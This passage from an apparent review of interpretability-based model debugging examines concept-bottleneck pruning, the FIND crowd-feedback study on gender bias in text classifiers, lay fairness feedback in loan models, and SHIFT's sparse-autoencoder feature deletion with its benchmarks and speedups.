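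### The bed class falls to zero

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, found a larger failure. Their model replaces the linear layer with a sum of curves, one per concept, which they extract from an ensemble of decision trees. A typical curve is flat except for a steep rise at the score where the concept becomes recognisable. They compared this model with a linear one on six MetaShift scenarios, allowing each model about ten concepts per class. They then set the contributions of the spurious concepts to zero without refitting. The table gives overall accuracy.

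| Training → test | Linear (%) | Non-linear (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bed with cat → dog | 90.6 → 76.4 | 91.2 → 91.2 |
| Bed with dog → cat | 91.8 → 77.4 | 90.2 → 88.0 |
| Table with books → cat | 82.4 → 82.4 | 79.2 → 78.6 |
| Table with books → dog | 80.0 → 78.2 | 82.4 → 82.8 |
| Table with cat → dog | 82.2 → 77.2 | 82.2 → 80.2 |
| Table with dog → cat | 83.2 → 77.2 | 83.6 → 78.0 |
| Average | 85.0 → 78.1 | 84.8 → 83.1 |

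In the first scenario, the linear model's accuracy on beds fell from 78% to 0%. Its accuracy on the other four classes held steady or improved, so overall accuracy still looked respectable. The non-linear model's accuracy on beds fell only from 87% to 82%. It tolerated pruning much better but hardly benefited in any scenario.

The vector for "cat" probably responds to dogs as well, which would explain why the model needs that concept to recognise a bed with a dog on it. The confound would then have helped the model on the test images too, because a furry pet indoors would still suggest a bed. The 2022 user study removed the confound from the test images altogether, which gives pruning a better chance of helping.

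### Why the results differ

Sparsity is one likely reason. Bénard and colleagues report that the reproduction found about 500 non-zero weights in a post-hoc model for CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 50 per class. If the 2022 MetaShift models were similarly dense, pruning four concepts left plenty of evidence, whereas pruning may leave little for a class with only ten. But a dense model is hard to inspect. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023) reports from human studies that explanations with more than 32 concepts are much less useful in practice. People who see only the top ten concepts can also miss a confound that appears again under another name further down the list.

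The concepts also differed. The user study took them from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that supplied parts and properties of each class, so the remaining concepts were likely to be relevant. Bénard and colleagues used Broden, a general collection of objects, settings and textures. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the 2022 known-confound experiment also used Broden and still showed a small gain.

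The participants who chose concepts in the 2022 study did far better than chance, but those in the reproduction did slightly worse than random pruning. Bénard and colleagues knew the confound and chose the concepts themselves, but their linear model still collapsed, so good judgement about concepts is evidently not enough.

Refitting probably matters most. Bénard and colleagues tested it on the waterbird photographs by removing background concepts such as "harbor" and "lake", with and without refitting on the concepts that remained. These are the results for their non-linear model:

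| Group | Before (%) | Removed (%) | Removed and refitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 58.0 | 97.7 | 68.1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 34.9 | 11.7 | 41.3 |
| Landbirds on land | 99.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| Waterbirds on water | 89.3 | 36.1 | 82.7 |

Removal alone made the model answer "landbird" far too often. With refitting, both of the groups that the confound had harmed improved, at some cost to waterbirds on water. Refitting helped the linear model in the same way, raising accuracy from 61.2% to 74.5% for landbirds on water and from 22.1% to 35.2% for waterbirds on land. (Its results for removal alone, 0% on those two groups and 100% on the others, look doubtful. Bénard and colleagues call it a trivial predictor, but a model that always gives one answer would score 100% on both groups of one kind of bird.)

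### Names that don't fit

All of this assumes that a concept's score measures what its name describes. *Concept Bottleneck Models* gives a reason to doubt this. In one test, concepts read out of an ordinary network after training had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for a network trained on those concepts.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that high accuracy doesn't settle the matter, because concepts made of random numbers can be competitive too. Suppose the feature vectors really vary in only m directions, so that f(x) = Uz for a list z of m numbers. If each row of a table P is a random "concept", the scores are s = PUz. With at least m such concepts, the final layer can recover the feature vector exactly,

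f(x) = U(PU)⁺s

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, and then classify as the original network did. The names play no part in this.

The same algebra implies that if at least m concepts remain after pruning, the refitted layer can reconstruct everything the pruned concept measured, including the confound. A strict limit on the number of concepts guards against this but brings back the risk of collapse.

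Schmalwasser and colleagues also trace wrong names to two sources. Concepts learned from Broden may fail because its images look different from those of the task. Labels from a vision-language model such as CLIP may contain consistent errors, for example if the model always applies "sky" and "clouds" together. Random errors do less harm because they can cancel out.

Deleting concepts because their names seem irrelevant can remove information the model uses. In a linear model for CIFAR-10, Bénard and colleagues found 13 positive concepts that were clearly irrelevant, including "horse's foot" for frogs. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%, with no shift in the data. Setting five such concepts to zero in the non-linear model lowered accuracy only from 96.2% to 95.1%.

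### Refitting without restoring the confound

Enouen and Galhotra, whose participants had lowered worst-group accuracy by pruning a post-hoc model, developed a retraining method called CBDebug to deal with both dangers. It keeps the rejected concepts' scores and uses them to rebalance the training images. A second classifier learns to tell real pairs of scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If it gives an image a probability η of coming from the shuffled set, that image receives the weight

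u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose half of the images show waterbirds, half show landbirds, and 95% of each kind appear on their usual background. Waterbirds on land then make up 2.5% of the real pairs but 25% of the shuffled ones, so an ideal classifier gives them a weight of 10. Waterbirds on water get about 0.53. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the label, so a refit model is less likely to rely on it again. CBDebug also alters images that fit the confound, for instance by combining a waterbird on water with a picture of bamboo, so that training doesn't depend on a few heavily weighted images.

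Enouen and Galhotra report that CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by up to 26% over the unedited model. But the method depends on the concepts being named correctly. If the score for "beach" doesn't track beaches, the weights will balance the wrong property and leave the confound in place.

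## Does disabling learned features make a text classifier fairer?

When a classifier relies on a person's sex as a confound, deleting the features that encode it should make the classifier fairer as well as more accurate. *FIND* was an early direct test of this idea. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) surveyed 15 studies that used human feedback on explanations to repair a language-processing model. *FIND* was the only one that collected feedback on learned features. The others mostly collected corrected labels, words or rules.

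### Thirty features, each with a word cloud

The classifiers in *FIND* were small convolutional networks with 30 filters, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. Each filter computes a value for every phrase of its length in the text and keeps only the highest, which becomes one entry of the feature vector f. In "I love my new shoes", a two-word filter's highest value might come from "love my".

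A single phrase sets the feature's value in each text, so Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues collected these phrases from all the training texts and displayed them as a word cloud. Phrases that activate the feature more strongly appear in larger type.

Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website, judged each cloud. In the main experiments, they chose one of the two classes or "it could be either". The researchers disabled a feature if the majority did not choose the class that its weights supported. A feature could therefore be disabled because its phrases looked irrelevant or because they pointed to the opposite class. The researchers set each disabled feature's column in the mask to zero, then froze the filters and refitted the final layer on the original training data. With 12 features disabled, refitting adjusts only 38 values, which are two weights for each of the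 18 remaining features and two constants.

### Do people's ratings predict the damage?

The first experiment tested whether people can judge features from word clouds. The researchers trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews, so that some features would be useful and others would not. They ranked the 30 features by the workers' ratings and disabled them in blocks of ten. They did the same with LSTMs, which read a text word by word. The table gives macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) for three networks of each kind.

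| Features disabled | Convolutional, restaurants | Convolutional, products | LSTM, restaurants | LSTM, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| Ten best rated | 0.676 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Ten in the middle | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| Ten worst rated | 0.743 | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.817 |

For the convolutional networks, the ratings correctly predicted the order of the damage on both tasks. The experiment only compared blocks of ten features, so it doesn't show that the rating of a single feature is reliable. The small gain from disabling the worst features on restaurant reviews is well within the variation between networks.

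For the LSTM on restaurant reviews, the ratings did not predict the harm from disabling features, since disabling the middle-rated block did more harm than disabling the best-rated one. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect the word clouds were the problem, because an LSTM feature can depend on the whole text and a few prominent words may describe it badly. The features were also highly redundant. Disabling 20 of the 30 lowered macro F1 by less than four points, so there was little harm to predict.

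### Surgeons and nurses

The second experiment measured gender bias in two tasks: telling surgeons from nurses and detecting abusive posts. The table shows averages over three networks. FPED and FNED again measure the gaps in error rates.

| Task | Who chose the features | Features disabled | Macro F1 | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | – | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Biographies | Crowd | 11.33 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
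| Biographies | One annotator, strict rule | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abusive posts | – | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Abusive posts | Crowd | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| Abusive posts | One annotator, strict rule | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

On the biographies, the crowd's choices cut FPED by a third and FNED by more than half. The workers kept features that responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise", because such phrases point to an occupation. The researchers then asked one annotator to disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gender word, even if the phrases also described the job, and this reduced both measures further.

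The strict rule disabled only slightly more features than the crowd did, and macro F1 was almost the same. The additional improvement therefore came from which features the annotator removed rather than how many.

However, the edited classifiers made more mistakes. With the crowd's choices, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.5%, or about 20 more errors among the 1,278 test biographies. Because total errors rose while both gaps shrank, results must have worsened for male surgeons, female nurses or both, whom the classifier used to classify well. The researchers don't report error rates for each group, so it is unclear how much female surgeons and male nurses gained.

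### The crowd's choices made an abuse detector less fair

For the second task, the networks learned from about 10,000 posts in a Twitter dataset, and the researchers counted racist and sexist posts as abusive. Earlier research had found that classifiers trained on this dataset tend to flag harmless texts about women.

Disabling the 12 features that the crowd rejected raised FPED from 0.232 to 0.303 and raised FNED slightly. Bias also rose when the researchers tested the same networks on comments from Wikipedia talk pages.

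They then applied the strict rule, which they called "brutal", and disabled 18 of the 30 features. Bias fell on three of the four measures, while FPED on the Wikipedia comments stayed close to its original value. Macro F1 fell by four points on the Twitter posts and by one on the Wikipedia comments. The drop on Twitter was mostly in detecting abuse, where F1 fell from 0.682 to 0.614. The fairness gains were uncertain, since in significance tests the strict version had clearly lower bias than both other versions on the biographies, but not on the Twitter posts.

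Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni later cited gender bias in abusive-language detection as an example of a fault that *FIND* handles well. The strict rule did handle it well, though with a drawback, but the crowd made the bias worse.

FPED is also harder to interpret here than for the biographies. With two groups, it equals the gap between their false positive rates when every text belongs to exactly one group, but many posts presumably mention neither sex. Suppose the detector flags 10% of all harmless posts, 25% of those that mention women and 20% of those that mention men. FPED is then 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, although the rates for the two sexes differ by only 0.05. The rise to 0.303 could therefore mean that the detector flags a larger share of harmless posts about women, or about people of either sex.

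### Do mixed features explain the failure?

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that many of the remaining features responded to phrases both abusive and gendered, such as "these girls are terrible". The workers had good reason to call these phrases abusive, so the features stayed. Bias fell when the strict rule removed these mixed features, which supports this explanation. But the strict rule also removed six more features than the crowd did, and the study did not compare its effect with that of removing 18 features at random.

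The biography classifier's bias fell even though it also had mixed features and the crowd workers kept them. Mixed features can explain why some bias remains after an edit, but something else must have increased the other classifier's bias.

Refitting is a likely cause. Suppose an abuse detector has two features, one for hostile words in general and one for phrases such as "these girls are terrible". Both have a weight of 1, and the constant is −0.8. A harmless post about girls activates only the second feature, at 0.5, and scores 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the detector doesn't flag it. The crowd then rejects the general feature because its phrases "could be either", and refitting doubles the other weight to compensate. The same post now scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the detector flags it. A harmless post about boys activates neither feature, so it scores −0.8 before and after refitting. Comparing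 the final-layer weights before and after refitting would show whether this happened in *FIND*, but *FIND* doesn't report them.

An experiment with images gives some support to this account. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, studied a classifier that recognises 200 activities, such as frying, from scores for named concepts. They measured bias amplification, which is how much better a person's gender can be guessed from the model's predictions than from the true labels, after random errors are added to the labels to match the model's performance. Bias amplification did not fall when they removed gendered concepts and retrained the final layer. When they instead set those concepts to zero and left the other weights unchanged, it fell by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points from 8.2%, and accuracy fell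 by about 0.6 points.

Tong and colleagues think that the retrained layer used gender information in the remaining concepts. This was easy because they had removed only about 50 concepts from a list that initially held 1,976. The concepts' names also didn't reliably show which ones carried gender information. When they trained the model to predict gender, its ten strongest concepts for men included "clay" and "a mat" as well as "a necktie". They used a language model or a gender classifier to select the concepts to remove, so the experiment tests refitting, not human judgement. *FIND* also refitted its biography classifiers but kept the benefit, which may be because only 18 or 19 features remained through which the bias could return.

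If a feature mixes gender with abuse, turning it down should reduce false alarms but also make the classifier miss some real abuse. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, found this pattern in a toxicity detector built on ModernBERT, a language model. They froze the trained detector and learned a multiplier for each of its concepts, along with a small correction to the constants. They trained the multipliers to keep the detector's predictions largely intact while reducing false alarms on comments that mention an identity, such as a religion or a sexual orientation.

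The detector ranked a toxic comment without an identity term above a harmless comment with one 93.4% of the time, up from 90.5%. But it ranked a toxic comment with an identity term above a harmless comment without one 95.1% of the time, down from 97.0%. F1 fell by one point. Swapping one identity for another in a comment changed its score about half as much as before. The multipliers allow partial suppression, which suits a mixed feature better than either keeping or deleting it entirely. Separating the mixture first would be better still, and SHIFT, a later method, attempts this with sparse features.

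In the Twitter data, references to women are also partly legitimate evidence of abuse, because sexist posts count as abusive and a post often has to refer to women to be sexist. A nurse's biography, by contrast, gives the same evidence about the job whether it says "he" or "she". The strict rule may have reduced performance so much more on abuse detection than on biographies because it removed valid evidence along with the bias.

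### Shifted data

*FIND* did better at reducing reliance on words that had nothing to do with the task. In the third experiment, the networks learned to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism. Several features for atheism responded to people's names, such as Keith and Schneider. The crowd's votes disabled an average of 14.33 of the 30 features. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup messages but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects. On the web pages, F1 for atheism rose by about 15 points from 0.567.

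The effects were much smaller for networks trained on reviews of clothes. The crowd rejected six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appears in positive reviews but doesn't express an opinion. Macro F1 went from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothes, from 0.695 to 0.701 on music and from 0.793 to 0.797 on a mixture of products. Most of the original features already detected opinions that apply to any product, so there was less to repair.

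The newsgroup task suits crowd workers because they can judge whether a feature is relevant to a class. Anyone can say that "Keith" could belong to either atheism or Christianity. But in abuse detection, a worker can correctly judge "these girls are terrible" to be abusive and still keep a feature that makes the classifier unfair to women.

### Whose idea of fairness?

The workers in *FIND* judged which features were relevant, but the researchers decided what counted as fair. They told the workers not to treat gender words as evidence for either class. When bias remained, they gave one annotator a stricter rule. They also suggest that *FIND* could reduce religious and racial bias at the same time, but they measured only gender bias. Other researchers might have protected other groups, or accepted more bias in exchange for catching more abuse.

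Several studies have asked lay people what they consider fair. All of them concern loan decisions, and participants changed labels or the weights of input features, such as income, rather than components of a neural network. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022) trained a simple model on 700 of 1,000 past loan decisions and showed 388 people its decisions on the other 300 applications. The model accepted foreigners at 0.72 times the rate of citizens, compared with 0.85 in the full data set. A common rule of thumb treats any ratio below 0.8 as unfair. Participants could mark decisions as unfair and change how much each of 26 attributes counted.

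*Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants' feedback made the model fairer in an earlier study, but that study used only one fairness measure and one attribute. Taka and colleagues therefore ran two larger tests with a more complex model, an ensemble of decision trees that used 49 features of each applicant. In the first, 58 people gave feedback without seeing its effects. In the second, 66 people saw two fairness measures change as their own copy of the model retrained, and they could undo their last step.

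Afterwards, the researchers pooled all participants' feedback and retrained one model on it. The table shows the results of reversing the outcomes that participants had called unfair and adding those cases to the training data. For the second study, it also shows the results when the researchers used the participants' feature weights as well. Each ratio is the acceptance rate of the group accepted least often divided by that of the group accepted most often, so 1 means equal rates. Consistency measures individual fairness, which here means whether similar applicants get the same decision.

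| Measure | Study 1, before | Study 1, relabelled | Study 2, before | Study 2, relabelled | Study 2, relabelled and reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 66.6 | 65.0 | 69.9 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| Consistency | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Ratio, gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Ratio, marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Ratio, age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

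In the first study, all three ratios improved slightly, and the groups' error rates moved closer together. But the gap between the groups widened in the share of accepted applicants who repaid without difficulty. Individual fairness got slightly worse as measured by consistency, and about 7% worse as measured by the Theil index, a measure of inequality from economics.

In the second study, relabelling helped only with marital status, and adding the feature weights made all three ratios worse than in the original model. The gender ratio fell from an acceptable level to below 0.8. The weights did no such harm in the first study. In this kind of model, a weight affects how likely training is to consider a feature, not how much the feature counts, so a participant who lowers the weight on "gender" may not get the change they expect.

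The participants had different views of fairness, so the results do not simply show that they were bad at it. When asked, 31 of the 66 said that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them, 25 wanted no protected group to be disproportionately disadvantaged, and 9 wanted similar people to get similar treatment. A measure of group fairness captures only the second of these views. Many participants also changed features that fairness measures usually ignore. In the first study, more people adjusted the weight of car ownership than that of any other feature, and on average they lowered it. Pooling the feedback then merged conflicting opinions, and each person in the second study had seen only the effect of their own feedback. A majority vote on word clouds hides the same kind of disagreement.

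Heidrich, Slany and colleagues (2023) avoided such disagreement in *FairCaipi* by simulating the user. Their program selects the loan application the model is least certain about and lists the features that most influenced the prediction. If being female counted towards a bad credit rating, or being male towards a good one, the simulated user objects. The program then adds a copy of the applicant with the other gender and the same rating, and retrains the model.

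After 100 rounds on a German data set, the average gap in error rates between men and women had fallen from 0.157 to 0.091, and accuracy had risen from 73% to 76%. Some of that gain may come from more training data, because the program also added up to 100 newly labelled applicants. The test set contained only 300 people. Heidrich and colleagues acknowledge that real users may miss less obvious bias, for example when several innocent-looking features together reveal someone's gender. The simulation shows what a user with one fixed, explicit idea of fairness could achieve, but not whether people would agree on that idea.

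Two searches of preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which people deleted components of a network and the researchers then measured the effect on demographic groups, though such a small search may have missed some. The closest is Enouen and Galhotra's experiment, which measured worst-group accuracy, but its groups were birds and objects on different backgrounds. Donnelly and colleagues measured no groups. They also knew which features should be removed, because they had added the coloured squares themselves, whereas there is no known correct answer for a feature that responds to "these girls are terrible".

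Recent work on demographic bias mostly uses programs to choose which features to change. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, describes a method that removes gender information from image embeddings by selecting sparse features automatically. Ranjbar and colleagues suggest letting users edit or suppress concepts themselves as future work.

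## Can people delete features inside a language model?

The crowd workers in *FIND* could only accept or reject a whole unit, even when it mixed gender with abuse. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate such mixtures before anyone edits them. This second network represents a language model's activations using many more features than the model has units, with only a few active at a time.

### Subtracting one feature

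At every token, each layer of a language model passes on an activation x, a list of numbers. The autoencoder first computes how strongly each feature is active:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

W, b and c hold learned values, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Each feature i also has a direction vᵢ, a list of the same length as x. Together the active features nearly rebuild the activation:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

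The error ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises

‖ε‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with few features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained such autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters, on about 2 billion tokens. They gave each autoencoder 64 times as many features as the activation has units, and the reconstruction errors still made up 1 to 15% of the variance.

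To delete feature i, an editor subtracts its contribution at every token and lets the later layers run on the result:

x̃ = x − fᵢvᵢ

Suppose an activation has only two units and equals (1.7, 0.9). A feature for female pronouns has the direction (0.6, 0.8), a feature for hospital words has the direction (1, 0), both are active at strength 1, and the error is (0.1, 0.1). Subtracting the pronoun feature leaves (1.1, 0.1), with the hospital feature intact. Deleting a unit can't do this, because setting the second unit to zero leaves the pronoun feature's 0.6 in the first, and setting the first to zero also removes the hospital feature.

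The error stays in the activation after the deletion. If it contains information about gender, no deletion of features will remove that information.

### SHIFT, step by step

Marks and colleagues based an editing method, Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), on this subtraction. They tested it on biographies of professors and nurses. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender and occupation each predicted the label perfectly.

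They froze Pythia-70M, averaged its activations over each biography and trained a linear layer to predict the profession. Next they looked for the features behind the classifier's predictions. Deleting thousands of features one by one would take too long, so they estimated each effect from the slope of the loss:

change in loss ≈ −fᵢ × (slope of the loss with respect to fᵢ)

If a feature has strength 2 and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of strength, deleting the feature should raise the loss by about 0.6. This rate can change as the strength drops to zero, so the researchers averaged it over ten points. They found 67 features with a large effect.

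The researchers then judged each feature by hand. They looked at the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they deleted it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for deletion. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession and deleted them. As an optional last step, they refitted the linear layer on the same biased training set.

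The table shows results on a balanced test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is the share of people for whom the prediction matches the stereotype (professor for a man, nurse for a woman), so 50% means the predictions carry no information about gender.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
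| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Built on 20 keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with refitting | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 units deleted, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features deleted, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Since the four groups are equally large, the first two columns also show how much accuracy the edit lost on the people it was not meant to help. Average accuracy on male professors and female nurses, the only kinds of people in the training data, fell from 99.3% to 92.5% with deletion and recovered to 95.1% with refitting. On female professors and male nurses, it rose from 24.5% to 84.5% with deletion and to 91.1% with refitting.

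The success of refitting is surprising because gender alone is enough for a perfect score on the training data. The refitted layer would be expected to use whatever gender information remained, as the image classifier in Tong and colleagues' experiment apparently did. Instead, gender accuracy fell slightly, probably because little usable gender information was left. Marks and colleagues had deleted most of the influential features throughout the model, whereas Tong and colleagues removed only a small share of their concepts. Marks and colleagues did not need to test refitting alone, because refitting the unedited model on the same biased data would just reproduce the original classifier.

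### What the skyline says about human judgement

Marks and colleagues had planned to judge units the same way, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Volunteers from a machine learning community rated the interpretability of features and units from 0 to 100. The features with the most influence on this task averaged 81.5, and the most influential units averaged 36.0.

The researchers used a "skyline" in place of human judgement, meaning a selection based on information an editor would not normally have. For the unit version, they used the balanced set's gender labels to find the 55 units that contributed most to gender accuracy. Deleting those units still left gender accuracy at 73.2%, so units would have been a poor choice of what to delete, even for an editor who could interpret them.

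The feature skyline picked 55 of the 67 features in the same way. It matched the human selection on profession accuracy but had lower worst-group accuracy. Marks and colleagues conclude that their judgements were highly informative, since people who saw no gender labels did as well as a procedure that used them.

That is fair, but the test is easier than it looks, because any two selections of 55 features out of 67 have at least 43 in common. Even careless judges would have agreed with the skyline on most deletions. A comparison with 55 features deleted at random would show how much the judgement added, but Marks and colleagues don't report one. A person could also do better than the skyline, because it ranks features only by their effect on gender accuracy. It can therefore delete a mixed feature that helps the model recognise professions and that a person would keep.

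The skyline's worst-group accuracy also looks doubtful. With four groups of equal size, a profession accuracy of 88.5% and a gender accuracy of 54.3% imply that no group can score below 68.4%, yet the published figure is 62.9%. The other rows of the table are consistent. The human selection may therefore have beaten the skyline by less than the 13 points reported.

In this experiment, the researchers themselves judged which features were irrelevant, and they knew the confound was gender because they had constructed it. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove confounds that nobody has identified in advance. The method doesn't require knowing the confound, but an editor who doesn't know what to look for may find it much harder to tell which features are irrelevant.

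### When the autoencoder lacks the feature

An editor can only reject features that the autoencoder has learned. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) argue in *Decoding Dark Matter* that autoencoders trained on general text miss rare concepts, and they propose training them further on text from the domain of interest. For the biographies, they started from five examples, retrieved 8 million tokens of similar text from a large collection and trained the autoencoders on it.

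Without refitting, worst-group accuracy was 88.5% with the specialised autoencoders and 76.0% with ordinary SHIFT. However, Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels to choose which features to delete, and tuned the number of deletions. Their figures for ordinary SHIFT exactly match those Marks and colleagues obtained when people judged the features, so part of the gain may come from the different way of choosing features.

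They also cut the general autoencoders down to an eighth of their features, to imitate autoencoders that lack many concepts. Worst-group accuracy after deletion was then only 48.6%. Refitting raised it to 57.1% but left gender accuracy at 68.8%. This supports the explanation that refitting worked so well in the original experiment because little gender information was left.

### SHIFT as a benchmark

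Researchers who develop sparse autoencoders need a way to compare them, and SHIFT gives them a practical task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned it into an automatic benchmark, Spurious Correlation Removal. They train a classifier on biased data, delete a fixed number of features and compute

score = (accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

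SHIFT's own results on Pythia-70M would give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

In one version of the benchmark, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judges the features instead of a person. It reads the five passages that activate a feature most and the five words the feature promotes, then rates the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted its instructions using 60 examples they had labelled by hand. Its agreement with their labels was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lower score was for gender, the concept an editor of these biographies most needs to recognise.

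A faster version has no judge at all. It trains a probe, a simple linear detector, to predict the confound from the activations, and scores each feature by

(v · p) × (average strength when the confound is present − average strength when it is absent)

where v is the feature's direction and p holds the probe's weights. The benchmark deletes the features with the highest scores. Across many autoencoders, scores with and without the language model's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the simpler version ranks autoencoders in much the same way.

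The benchmark replaces the person with a probe that needs gender labels, which SHIFT was designed to work without. A high score shows that the autoencoder has separated gender from profession, but not that a person looking through the features would notice the problem. The score also uses average accuracy, so it can miss harm to one group.

For Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, Karvonen and colleagues' classifiers relied mostly on profession even though gender predicted the label equally well. The benchmark therefore treats profession as the confound and deletes it, which leaves more room for improvement. For professors and nurses, gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83% and profession accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. This is a reasonable test of whether an autoencoder separates two concepts, but it produces a classifier that nobody would want to use.

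The benchmark has helped researchers improve the autoencoders. Marks and colleagues' procedure used 16 autoencoders at different places in Pythia-70M and reached 88% profession accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% with a single autoencoder of a newer design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features at each token.

### A faster search

In larger models, estimating the effect of every feature becomes expensive because each estimate requires slopes from a backward pass through the model. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid this with a method called CircuitLasso. They run the model forward once on each biography, store the features' strengths at one layer and fit a linear prediction of the label:

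minimise (prediction error) + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

The penalty pushes most weights to zero, and a person inspects the features that keep large weights. As in SHIFT, the person picks out the features related to gender, and the researchers delete them. The times in the table don't include the inspection.

| Model | Method | Profession accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
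|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 258 |
| Pythia-70M | SHIFT, refitted | 93.1 | 89.0 | 356 |
| Pythia-70M | CircuitLasso | 90.5 | 75.8 | 37 |
| Pythia-70M | CircuitLasso, refitted | 94.2 | 88.7 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SHIFT | 72.8 | 43.7 | 371 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SHIFT, refitted | 94.2 | 92.4 | 477 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CircuitLasso | 77.5 | 50.5 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CircuitLasso, refitted | 95.1 | 92.9 | 73 |
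| Gemma-2-9B | SHIFT | 77.1 | 67.9 | 908 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SHIFT, refitted | 96.0 | 90.3 | 1,056 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CircuitLasso | 81.5 | 69.8 | 107 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CircuitLasso, refitted | 96.9 | 91.5 | 125 |

Without refitting, CircuitLasso was seven to eight times as fast as SHIFT, with similar or slightly better accuracy. It saved about 13 minutes on the largest model. A person had to look at 41 to 71 features in these experiments, which could easily take longer than 13 minutes, so the practical saving is probably modest until the models become much larger.

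The Gemma results matter more for an editor. Before editing, worst-group accuracy was 4.1% on Gemma-2-2B and 23.4% on Gemma-2-9B. Deletion alone brought gender accuracy close to 50% with either method, so the confound was gone, but profession accuracy stayed at 73 to 82%. For SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B, the published figures imply accuracy of about 44% on one of the two groups that go against the stereotype and 99% on the other. A classifier produces this pattern when it predicts one of the two professions far too often.

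The toy classifier of nurses and surgeons failed in the same way, and for the same reason, after its pronoun feature was deleted. The edited activations still contained the information about profession, since refitting raised accuracy above 94%, but the old weights and constant no longer suited them. Refitting looks like an optional improvement on Pythia-70M, but the deletion isn't usable on the Gemma models without it.

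Yin and colleagues' comparison also includes a simpler classifier that receives only the similarity between a biography and a set of chosen concepts. Marks and colleagues built theirs from 20 keywords such as "hospital" and "tenure". On Gemma-2-9B, it reached 94.7% profession accuracy and 91.5% worst-group accuracy, matching the refitted CircuitLasso on the latter without an autoencoder or any features to inspect. When an editor already knows which concepts should count, specifying them may work as well as deleting the ones that shouldn't. Deletion has a clearer advantage when nobody can list the relevant concepts.

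### Features that match a concept but do nothing

SHIFT's judges saw some direct evidence of what each deletion would do, because they looked at the words whose probabilities changed. Researchers often rely on less direct evidence, taking a close match between a feature's direction and that of a known concept to mean that the feature represents the concept.

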